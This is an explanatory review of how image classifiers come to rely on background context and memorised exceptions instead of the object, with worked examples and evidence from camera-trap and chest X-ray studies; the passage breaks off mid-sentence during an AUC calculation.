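# Source-domain memorisation and shortcut predictions by vision models under distribution shift, and how to detect them

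## What it means to predict from context instead of the object

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow", usually with a score for how strongly it favours that label. Developers don't write the rule that links pixels to labels. They collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of these numbers, which makes it hard to tell from the numbers what rule the program has learned. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a rule that responds to grass will label most of them correctly, and the training procedure doesn't check whether the rule responds to the cow or the grass.

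A model that relies on context may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested ClarifAI, an image-labelling service, on photographs of cows. The service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a photograph taken in an Alpine pasture. For a seaside picture, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", with no animal among them. For another seaside picture, they included "mammal" but not "cow". These three photographs illustrate the problem but don't prove its cause, since the seaside cows may also have been smaller or at an odd angle.

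In this example, the pastures are the source domain, the setting the training images came from, and the beaches are the target domain, the setting where the model is used. A distribution shift is a change between the two. It can affect the images (sand in place of grass), the labels (fewer cows and more gulls) or the relation between them (grass no longer goes with cows). Context means everything in an image other than the object to be recognised, including the background, neighbouring objects, markings on the picture and traces left by the camera. A core feature is a property of the object itself that is relevant to its label, such as a cow's muzzle or outline.

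### Shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link in the data between context and label that holds in the source domain but may not hold elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on such a link, so a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a particular model never uses. The survey also separates links by origin. Some exist in the world, such as cows spending more time on grass than on sand. Others come from how people collected the pictures, as when only the photographs of one class carry a photographer's signature. More careful sampling would break the link between signature and label, but cows would still appear more often on grass than on sand.

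*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the term "shortcut learning" its current meaning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder tests, such as real-world use. Of all possible rules, only some fit the training images. Some of these fail on new images from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. Among the rules that work on those new images, shortcuts are the ones that fail on systematically different images, where the intended rule still works.

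Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, so it had learned locations. A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test, as would one that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Similarly, in the cow example, a model that responds to grass can still be highly accurate on held-out pasture photographs, however many the developer uses.

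The intended rule depends on the task. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 12 used causation, the usual criterion in statistics, to judge whether a correlation was spurious. Papers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80) or is something a human would not use (53). One of their examples is a photograph of an angler posing with a catch, which the ImageNet collection labels "tench", the name of the fish. The angler counts as context only because the label concerns the fish. Similarly, grass would be a core feature for a model meant to classify habitats. Anyone testing for shortcuts therefore has to specify the object and the question first.

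### Two meanings of memorisation

In source-domain memorisation, a model retains a pattern from its source domain, such as the link between grass and "cow", without necessarily retaining anything about a particular photograph. In instance memorisation, it retains information about one training image beyond what the general pattern of the data would supply. For example, it might correctly label a training picture of a cow in a barn because of a red bucket next to the cow, which wouldn't help it recognise any other cow.

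Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, put the distinction into a formula. Each image is a list of numbers

x = (x_y, γ·x_a, ε)

where x_y is the core feature, which depends only on the label y (cow or camel); x_a depends only on the background a (grass or sand); and ε is noise peculiar to that image. The factor γ sets how quickly training picks up the background. In their illustration, background and label agree in 90% of training images but only half of test images, so at test time the background carries no information about the animal. A model that relies on x_a has memorised the source domain, and one that relies on ε has memorised instances. The two can work together. When Bayat and colleagues left out the noise, the trained model ended up using the animal. With the noise present, it fitted the exceptions, such as cows on sand, through their individual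 noise and went on using the background for new images.

A common criterion for instance memorisation, due to Feldman, counts an image as memorised if a model classifies it correctly when trained with it but not when trained without it. This criterion would miss a model that labels every meadow "cow", because removing one pasture photograph leaves thousands of others that support the link, and the answer stays the same. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) applied an approximation of the criterion to images of prostate tissue. Networks trained on infrared images showed less instance memorisation than networks trained on ordinary stained slides. Yet they lost more accuracy between training and test patients (11.2 percentage points against 6.2), which Oh and colleagues attribute to spurious patterns shared across many images.

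### Four kinds of prediction

When the model trained on pasture images is used on coastal images, each answer is either right or wrong, and it depends mainly on either the animal or something else. This gives four kinds of answer.

A vision model can correctly label a cow on sand by its muzzle and outline. It can also label a cow on grass correctly from the context, using only the grass, but it would then return "cow" for a horse there or for the grass alone. *Model Science* (2025) describes such context-based predictions as right for the wrong reason and links them to the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up its trainer's cues.

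A model's mistake comes from context when the surroundings cause it, as when the model labels a cow on sand "camel". *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports a likely case in CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP strongly tended to label images with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object to be classified had nothing to do with trains. The paper bases this on a qualitative look at predictions grouped by background. A different background would not have prevented other mistakes, such as those made because the cow is blurred or half hidden behind a boat.

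A shortcut prediction is an answer, right or wrong, that depends more on context than on the object. Some answers are hard to classify this way. In a picture of a cow on grass, the cow and the grass may each be enough to produce the label, so removing either one doesn't change the answer. A model can also detect the object and still answer wrongly. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches, on pictures with swapped backgrounds. In about 14% of the pictures, the final answer was wrong even though at least 20 of the 196 patches, read separately, indicated the correct class.

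An invented example shows why the four kinds matter. Suppose the model labels 1,000 coastal images as follows.

| Kind of prediction | Images | Correct | Shortcut prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the object | 600 | yes | no |
| Right from context | 120 | yes | yes |
| Wrong from context | 180 | no | yes |
| Wrong for another reason | 100 | no | no |

Accuracy is 72%, because 720 answers are correct. Suppose also that someone has built a perfect error detector, which flags every wrong answer without access to the true labels. This task is generally called failure detection. The detector flags all 280 errors, of which 180 are shortcut predictions and 100 have nothing to do with context. It correctly leaves the other 120 shortcut predictions unflagged, because those answers are right. A perfect shortcut detector would flag all 300 shortcut predictions and none of the 100 errors unrelated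 to context.

If the cows move from the grassy strip to the sand, the 120 lucky answers become wrong, and accuracy falls from 72% to 60% provided the other 880 answers stay the same. The earlier error flags gave no sign of this loss. A second model that gets 720 images right from the object and 280 wrong for other reasons would start with the same accuracy and the same number of flagged errors, but moving the cows would not lower its accuracy.

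Detecting errors and detecting shortcuts are therefore different tasks, and the choice between them depends on the decision being made. Someone counting cows in today's photographs needs to know which labels are wrong, while someone deciding whether to use the model on the next stretch of coast needs to know which labels depend on the grass, including the correct ones. According to *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), predictions that are right for the wrong reasons typically pass standard validation and show up as errors only after deployment.

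### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Writing about shortcuts often fails to separate three claims: that accuracy fell after a shift, that the model used context, and that its use of context caused the fall. The first two can be true while the third is false. For example, a model may rely on grass but lose accuracy because of fog when tested on images from a coast with just as much grass.

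Showing that accuracy fell requires scoring the same model in the same way on labelled images from both domains, with the source test images kept out of training. The mix of classes also matters, because a target domain with more of the difficult species lowers accuracy even if no single species has become harder to recognise. Beery and colleagues found that their camera-trap classifiers made roughly twice as many errors at new sites. They compared the species mix and judged that it probably did not account for the loss. Comparing accuracy across sites does not identify the cause, since lighting and viewpoint also change with the site.

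Showing that a model used context requires an intervention, which means changing one part of the image and then checking the model's prediction. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four networks on full images from each of eight plant and farming datasets, then tested them on 20-by-20-pixel patches cut from the corners and centre of test images. The networks beat chance on six of the datasets.

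That result is weaker than it looks. On DeepWeeds, a nine-class set of weed photographs, patch accuracy was about 52% against a chance level of 11%, but it dropped to about chance when Dalal and colleagues gave every class the same number of test images. A network that predicts the most common class whenever a patch is uninformative would produce the same pattern. On OpenSprayer, another weed dataset, patch accuracy stayed above chance for all four networks after balancing, but some patches may have contained part of the plant. Success on a patch also shows only that the surroundings can support the right label, not that they determined the label of the whole photograph.

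If context caused the fall in accuracy, the model would have been more accurate had everything except the context changed. Suppose the model in the invented example scored 90% on pastures and 72% on the coast, a loss of 18 points. If replacing the backgrounds of all 1,000 coastal animals with pasture, while leaving the animals unchanged, raises accuracy to 87%, context accounts for 15 of the 18 points, and the other three need another explanation.

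Bersch and colleagues come close to this design. They pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds from which they had erased the original object, and measured the mismatch by how far apart the object's class and the background's original class lie inside trained classifiers. All 35 models they tested were less accurate on the worst-matched pairs than on the best-matched ones, by about 9 to 19 points. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. This is good evidence that a mismatched background can itself lower accuracy on average, although accuracy tended to rise with the mismatch on 76 of the 260 backgrounds they analysed individually. But the images are composites, and the experiment did not move any model from one real place to another, so it cannot show how much of the loss at a new camera site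 or hospital comes from context.

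## Why training makes a model rely on source-domain context

In source images, the context sometimes predicts the label more reliably than the object does. A model can then learn to rely on context even when the training procedure has no fault. A model can also rely on context when the object alone would be enough to identify every image, which needs a different explanation.

### When context is the better cue

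Suppose a model has to label animals "cow" or "camel", which are equally common, using only two cues. The object cue comes from the animal and points to the right label in 85% of images in both domains. The context cue comes from the ground and points to the right label in 95% of source images but only 50% of target images. The cues are independent given the label, so among cows, for example, the ground is just as likely to mislead when the animal is hard to make out as when it is clear.

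The most accurate rule for such cues is a weighted vote. The weight of each cue is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

object: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

context: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

When the cues agree, their weights add up to 4.68, which corresponds to a 99% chance that the shared answer is right. When they conflict, the context cue outweighs the object cue by 1.21, and the context cue's answer has a 77% chance of being right. The object cue therefore affects the model's confidence but never changes its answer. The table shows what happens to 10,000 images from each domain.

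| Cues that point to the right label | Source images | Target images | Answer of the best source predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,075 | 4,250 | right |
| Context only | 1,425 | 750 | right |
| Object only | 425 | 4,250 | wrong |
| Neither | 75 | 750 | wrong |

The predictor scores 95% in the source domain and 50% in the target domain. A rule based on the animal alone would score 85% in both, but adopting it would lower source accuracy by 10 points. Collecting more source images doesn't help, because they only make the estimates of 1.73 and 2.94 more precise.

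The result holds only when the animal is the weaker cue. If the animal cue were right 97% of the time, its weight would be 3.48 and it would determine the prediction whenever the two cues disagreed. If it were always right, the best predictor could ignore the ground. Yet networks also rely on context in tasks where the object's shape fully determines the label.

### Geometric and statistical skews

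In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why models learn to rely on context, using tasks designed to be easy. In these tasks, the object features fully determine the label and have the same distribution in every domain. Context takes only two values in training and is independent of the object features given the label, and the model receives it as a separate input.

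The analysis began with a max-margin classifier, a linear model with the smallest weights that still give every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. In the simplest version of the task, where one number describes the animal and another the background, this classifier gives the background no weight, however rare cows on sand and camels on grass are.

Real objects take many numbers to describe, and some are harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a model needed larger weights to fit more images from their object features, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They did not prove this result, but suspected it arises because larger collections contain more hard cases.

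This growth produces a "geometric skew". Most training images are typical (cows on grass, camels on sand) and a few are exceptions. A classifier could fit all of them using only the animal, but this takes large weights. It could also use the background for the typical images and the animal for the exceptions, which takes smaller weights because there are few exceptions. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that fit the training images, so it uses the background.

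Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions from the animal, divided by the size needed to fit all the images that way. With the background coded as +1 or −1, its weight w_context satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_context ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the background has a weight of at least 0.6. Swapping grass for sand then lowers the score of a typical cow by at least 1.2, so a cow that scored 1 now scores −0.2 or below and is classified as a camel. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the same swap changes the score little. A stronger correlation means fewer exceptions, so r falls and the weight on the background grows.

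The argument covers linear models, but Nagarajan and colleagues saw similar failures in a ResNet, a common type of image network. In one test, they added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images and matched its colour to the class in half of the training images. Accuracy fell by at least about 10 percentage points on test images where the colour no longer matched the class.

In another test, on images of cats and dogs, nearly all the training images were tinted blue and about 20 were tinted green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by about 20 points or more when every test image was green. A check for a link between tint and label would have found nothing. The correlation was in the difference between the green and blue colour channels. This difference contained a usable copy of the animal in the blue images and a reversed copy in the green ones.

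A statistical skew comes from the way training proceeds. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. At the start, all images have about the same error, so the typical ones outvote the exceptions and push up the weight on the background. The steps then shrink as the errors shrink, and undoing that early push takes extremely long. For the simplest version of the task and one common measure of error, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the equations exactly:

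w_object = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_context = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

Here p is the share of training images in which background and label agree, and t is training time. With p at 95%, the weight on the background is 62% of the weight on the animal at t = 10, 24% at t = 1,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000. With p at 50%, the background weight is zero throughout. A background weight smaller than the animal weight doesn't cause errors while both cues have their usual strength, but it can in a domain where the background signal is stronger or the animal fainter.

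To separate this effect from the geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced training set of digit images, in which context agreed with the label in half the images and disagreed in the rest. They then repeated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new cases to fit, so they leave the geometry unchanged. The network trained on the repeated images still relied more on context than the one trained on the balanced set, and a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10 gave the same result. But on CIFAR-10, even the network trained on the balanced set was not fully robust to changes in context, so the two skews don't fully explain why networks rely on it.

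### Predictive cues and available cues

A network may also rely on context because context is easier to extract from the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label in the training set (95% and 85% in the two-cue example). Availability is how easily the model can extract and use the feature.

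They tested the distinction on artificial data, where they could set each property separately. Each example was a list of 100 numbers that combined a core feature, which was right 90% of the time, with a shortcut feature, which was right at most that often. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the list. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1.

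When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks agreed with this. It found that linear networks have no bias towards available features, while networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, respond more to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and separation between the classes. The analysis relies on several approximations, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

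In images, cues that cover a larger area are more available. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. When the circle was four times as large relative to the square, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was the less reliable cue. The background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does.

The same pattern appeared in Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird was a 99% reliable cue in the training sets, yet as the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all made the networks rely more on the bird. These changes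 matter because without them it is easy to explain a model's use of any feature after the fact by saying the feature was more available. There is still no general measure of availability, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a "simple" feature.

Training also favours an available feature early on. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a two-layer network. In its task, the label depends on whether two object measurements match, while context is a single number that nearly always agrees with the label. The network's response to context grows exponentially at first. Once the network labels the typical examples correctly by a wide margin, the error signal weakens and the object rule remains suppressed.

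Accuracy then approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on exceptions, even when the network trains on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn the object rule if the context link were absent. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when this share is fixed, the network eventually learns the object rule too but still responds to context.

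### How memorising the exceptions removes the pressure to learn the object

A model that relies on context makes training errors only on the exceptions, the images where context suggests the wrong label. If it labels every animal on sand "camel", it gets the cows on sand wrong, and those errors should lead it to rely on the animal instead. In the experiment by Bayat and colleagues described earlier, this did not happen because the model could fit each exception using that example's individual noise.

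Because γ, the factor that multiplies the background feature, was set to 5, the model learned the background first and labelled the typical images correctly. The remaining errors came from the exceptions. The model fitted those exceptions by memorising their noise, which brought the training error to zero, so training gave it no further reason to use the animal.

They also proved a theorem for a linear model with n training images, d noise values per image and noise of size σ. As n grows and the penalty on large weights shrinks at a suitable rate, the model labels every training image correctly. If the noise vanishes, it also labels new images correctly. If it doesn't, the model's answer for any new image is simply the label that goes with the background, provided that two conditions hold:

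d ≫ log n

γ ≫ σ√(d/m), where m is the number of typical images

The first condition makes the noise patterns of different images almost unrelated, so the model can fit one exception without disturbing the others. The second makes the model learn the background faster than anything else. Accuracy then drops to 50% on the test set, where the background is uninformative.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks have no bias towards available features, which may seem to conflict with the role of γ. A likely reason for the difference is that their analysis averages over the whole distribution, so it includes no individual images that a model could memorise. Whitening rescales the inputs to equal variance and removes correlations between them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proves that, on the same kind of data that Bayat and colleagues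 studied, whitening makes a max-margin classifier insensitive to the scale of the background feature.

Some experiments with neural networks fit this account. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that the networks learned the colour early and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the bias towards colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label.

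Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where exceptions, the training examples that contradict a shortcut, helped models learn the true rule. They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even, with the largest integer as a shortcut. One two-layer model learned the true rule in 77% of runs when the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples, but in no runs when it agreed in half of them. They suggest that the exceptions remained unfitted and therefore dominated the later training steps. One-layer models showed no such benefit, and the experiment involved no images.

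The evidence from Waterbirds is more mixed. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported a ResNet's accuracy on training and test images. For the exceptions, accuracy was 48% in training and 36% in testing for landbirds on water, and 70% and 57% for waterbirds on land. For typical images, the gap was less than 1.5 percentage points. The larger gap for exceptions is a sign of memorisation, but the network also got many of the training exceptions wrong, so memorised exceptions can't entirely explain its reliance on the background.

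### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method called memorisation-aware training, or MAT. It needs a prediction for each training image from a model that did not train on that image. To get these, MAT uses two networks trained on random halves of the data, each of which labels the other half. Neither can have memorised the images it labels, so their mistakes tend to fall on the exceptions. MAT then adjusts these predictions for how often they match the true labels, and adds their logarithms to the scores of a new classifier during training:

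training probabilities = softmax(f(x) + log p_held-out(x))

Here f(x) is the new classifier's list of scores for image x, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose the adjusted prediction for a cow on sand is 90% camel and 10% cow. MAT adds −0.11 to the camel score and −2.30 to the cow score, so the new classifier must score cow about 2.2 higher than camel to reach even odds. For a cow on grass, with the percentages reversed, the cow score starts about 2.2 ahead. Because the added terms already account for what the background can contribute, the new classifier gains most by learning from the animal.

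Bayat and colleagues judged MAT by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, such as waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds, MAT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the misleading cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.5% and average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. Some loss of average accuracy is expected from the two-cue example, since giving up a useful cue lowers accuracy wherever that cue still predicts the label.

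Two earlier methods outperformed MAT on Waterbirds, reaching about 90.5% accuracy on the worst group. One of them simply gives more weight to images that a first model predicted poorly. The results therefore show that giving more weight to exceptions helps, but they don't establish that memorisation caused the original failure.

Memorisation can also be harmless. In a curve-fitting task with errors in the labels, Bayat and colleagues found that a model whose inputs contained a little noise unique to each example learned the true curve and used the noise only to fit the label errors. With ten times as much noise, the model only partly learned the curve.

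### From a training correlation to failure in a new domain

Even when context predicts the label in the source data, a model won't necessarily learn to follow it, and one that does won't necessarily fail. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, worked out when a model follows context and when doing so makes it fail. Li's minimal model has one object cue and one context cue, each with the value +1 or −1, and the cues are independent given the label. Li measures each cue by its correlation with the label, which is twice its accuracy minus one. The object cue has the same correlation γ in every domain, while the context cue has correlation ρ_source in training and ρ_target in testing. The two-cue example fits this model exactly, with γ = 0.70, ρ_source = 0.90 and ρ_target = 0.

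| Condition | What follows | In the two-cue example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ_source > 0 | Training gives context a positive weight | 0.90 > 0 |
| ρ_source > γ | The model follows context whenever the cues conflict | 0.90 > 0.70 |
| ρ_source > γ and ρ_target < γ | The model makes more errors than the object rule would | 0 < 0.70 |
| ρ_source > γ and ρ_target < 0 | The model is wrong more than half the time | Not met: accuracy is exactly 50% |

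A model can be perfectly accurate even if context is positively correlated with the label in its training data. Li proved that if the object cue is always right, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives context some weight, but always less than the object. The model then labels every image correctly in every domain, even if the correlation between context and label reverses, although the reversal narrows the margin in favour of the correct label.

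If the object cue is sometimes wrong, the model switches to the context rule once ρ_source exceeds γ. With several training sites, ρ_source is the average of the sites' context correlations, weighted by each site's share of the images. If half the images in the two-cue example came from a second site with a context correlation of only 0.30, the average would be 0.60, below the object's 0.70, and the model would use the animal. With only the original site, 1,000 images are enough for the context rule to beat the object rule in a direct comparison more than 99% of the time.

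Whether the switch does harm depends on the target domain. The model's error exceeds the object rule's by (γ − ρ_target)/2, which is 35 percentage points in the two-cue example. If context were instead right in 90% of target images, ρ_target would be 0.80 and the same model would score 90%. That is 5 points less than in the source domain, because context is less closely linked to the label, but 5 points more than the object rule would score.

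Li checked this on simulated data by training with γ = 0.55 and ρ_source = 0.80 and testing in two target domains. The formulas give the context rule an error of 65% in the domain where the context correlation was −0.30, and 15% in the one where it was 0.70, which is below the object rule's 22.5%. Training was identical in both cases, so no one could have predicted the outcome from the source data alone.

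The exact threshold applies to this simple model, in which both cues are single numbers of the same size. Experiments by Hermann and colleagues suggest that a neural network can switch to context earlier, while context is still less predictive than the other cue but more available. Comparing the two cues' accuracy in the source data could then miss the problem.

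## Evidence from new places, hospitals and cameras

Researchers can't tell from source data alone how much accuracy a classifier will lose elsewhere, so they test it on images from other settings. Camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement, are well suited to this. Each site supplies many images with nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the scene.

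### Twenty camera sites

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera-trap sites in the American Southwest. They kept to one region so that the animals would stay broadly the same while the backgrounds changed. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and trained it to recognise 15 animal classes, using images taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. They tested it on images taken at the same ten sites on odd-numbered days and on images from nine other sites. They used the last site to decide when to stop training.

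They did this once with whole images and once with images cropped to the rectangles that annotators had drawn around the animals. The results below exclude images without animals.

| Input | Error at training sites | Error at new sites | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |

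Cropping more than halved the error at both training sites and new ones, and it roughly halved the percentage-point increase in error from training sites to new ones. The relative increase, however, was larger with crops. The odds of a wrong answer (wrong answers divided by right ones) rose 3.0-fold for whole images and 2.7-fold for crops. Whether cropping narrowed the gap therefore depends on the measure, and the results don't establish that it made the network less dependent on its training sites.

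More training images from the same sites helped little. With a quarter, half and all of the images, accuracy on crops from new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten. They estimated that a class needed about 500 training examples to reach a given error rate at the training sites and 10,000 to reach it at new ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points.

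### Background and its rivals

The background is a plausible cause of the gap. Each site had its own mix of species, so a network that could recognise the site could use it to help predict the animal. But the sites also differed in lighting, with some cameras using infrared at night and others a white flash, and in the distances and angles at which animals passed. Some of the network's mistakes could have happened in front of any background. In one sequence from a new site, it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84, and in another it confused cats with bobcats.

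The comparison between whole images and crops doesn't isolate the background either. A crop still contains some vegetation, and the animal still shows the site's lighting and the camera's noise. Cropping also enlarges the animal, because the network resizes every input to 299 by 299 pixels. A distant coyote that covers a few pixels of the whole image fills most of the crop. The lower error on crops could come from the extra detail as much as from the missing scenery.

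The score at the training sites may also be too high. Training and test days alternated, so a test image could show the same vegetation, and perhaps the same individual animal, as a training image from the day before. Beery and colleagues alternated the days to keep seasonal change out of the comparison, which splitting the data at a single date would not have done, but this made the test easier than ordinary use at the same site would be.

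Locating animals was less sensitive to a change of site than naming them. Beery and colleagues trained two detectors, programs that draw a box around each animal, and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding all the animals without drawing false boxes. Scores fell from about 77% at the training sites to 70–71% at new ones. When the detectors could use the most confident box from a short sequence of frames, scores fell by less than one percentage point.

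Accuracy fell at new sites, but the experiment doesn't show that the network used the background or that the background caused the drop, because Beery and colleagues never changed the background while keeping the animal the same. Later accounts often claim more. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as demonstrating that models associate species with the backgrounds of particular stations instead of with the animals. This is a reasonable hypothesis about the result, but the experiment didn't test it.

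### Camera-trap recognition in 2026

Many current systems use a detector such as MegaDetector to find the animals, then a classifier to name the species in each crop. Cropping hasn't removed the problem of new places. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained a version of CLIP on crops from an African dataset. Its accuracy was 84.77% on that dataset, but 16.17% on American crops from the dataset that Beery and colleagues built. The American crops included species missing from the training images, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from changes in background, light or camera.

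Broader training helps at many sites. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on biological images and text, at 546 cameras. The model was given a list of the species expected at each camera but no training images from that camera. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at another 162. Predicting which group a new site will fall into remains an open problem.

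Training the model further on images from the site can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the method. Jeon and colleagues trained on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested on the next period, usually about a month. Ordinary further training lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras that they report individually, and the average fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Adjusting only a small part of the model and compensating for rare species instead raised the average to 82.2%.

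They attribute the failure to the small number of training images for some species and to changes in both the species and the background from one period to the next. A single camera can therefore record several domains over a year. The more careful procedure recovered so much accuracy without altering the background that the imbalance between species probably accounts for a large part of the loss. The study shows that accuracy varies between sites and over time, but it did not test whether the model used the background.

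Accuracy at new sites can also be high. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted DeepFaune, a European species classifier, to British wildlife and tested it on images from a separate citizen-science project. Of the 21,640 test images, 1,039 were exact copies of images in the training archive, so Fergus removed every sequence that contained one. On the remaining 20,212 images, two adapted versions and the latest original DeepFaune scored between 88.8% and 91.4%, with credit for coarse labels such as "squirrel". On a smaller set from contributors with no copied images, the three models scored between 89.9% and 90.6%.

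Possible overlap in camera sites therefore made little difference to these scores, although the smaller set had fewer species. Fergus didn't run the same test on images from the training sites, so the size of any fall is unknown. The study also shows how a mismatch in labels can look like a failure to generalise. The original DeepFaune scored 91.4% with coarse labels but only 56.5% when it had to name the exact species, partly because it has no separate labels for red and grey squirrels.

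Researchers still report high scores from familiar sites. Fergus and colleagues released a British wildlife detector in June 2026 with an average precision of 0.984, but its training and test images came from the same pool of cameras. They acknowledge this and leave performance at new sites to future work. They also cite an older study of Canadian park images, in which the best model scored 95.6% at its training locations but 68.7% at others.

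### Pneumonia and the hospital

In medicine, the equivalent of a camera site is a hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

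The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested all three on new patients. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
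|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The first two networks did significantly worse at each other's hospital than at their own. Their lower scores in Indiana could be chance, because that test set contained only 39 images with pneumonia. The third network scored 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai, but 0.931 when Zech and colleagues pooled the two sets of test images. Its score in Indiana was 0.815, which is well below the pooled score but no lower than its score within either original hospital. The pooled score needs explaining, because it is far higher than the score on either test set alone.

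This happens because AUC compares random pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In the full collection, about 91% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. The pairs therefore divide as follows.

| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% |
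| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% |

A rule that ignores the patient's lungs, and gives every Mount Sinai image one score and every NIH image a lower one, has an AUC of about 0.86. It correctly ranks pairs in which the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the image without it is from NIH, and it misranks pairs in which the hospitals are reversed. Two images from the same hospital tie, and each tie counts as half. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and obtained an AUC of 0.861.

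Now suppose a network follows the same rule between hospitals, but within each hospital ranks images as well as the third network did. Its pooled AUC would be

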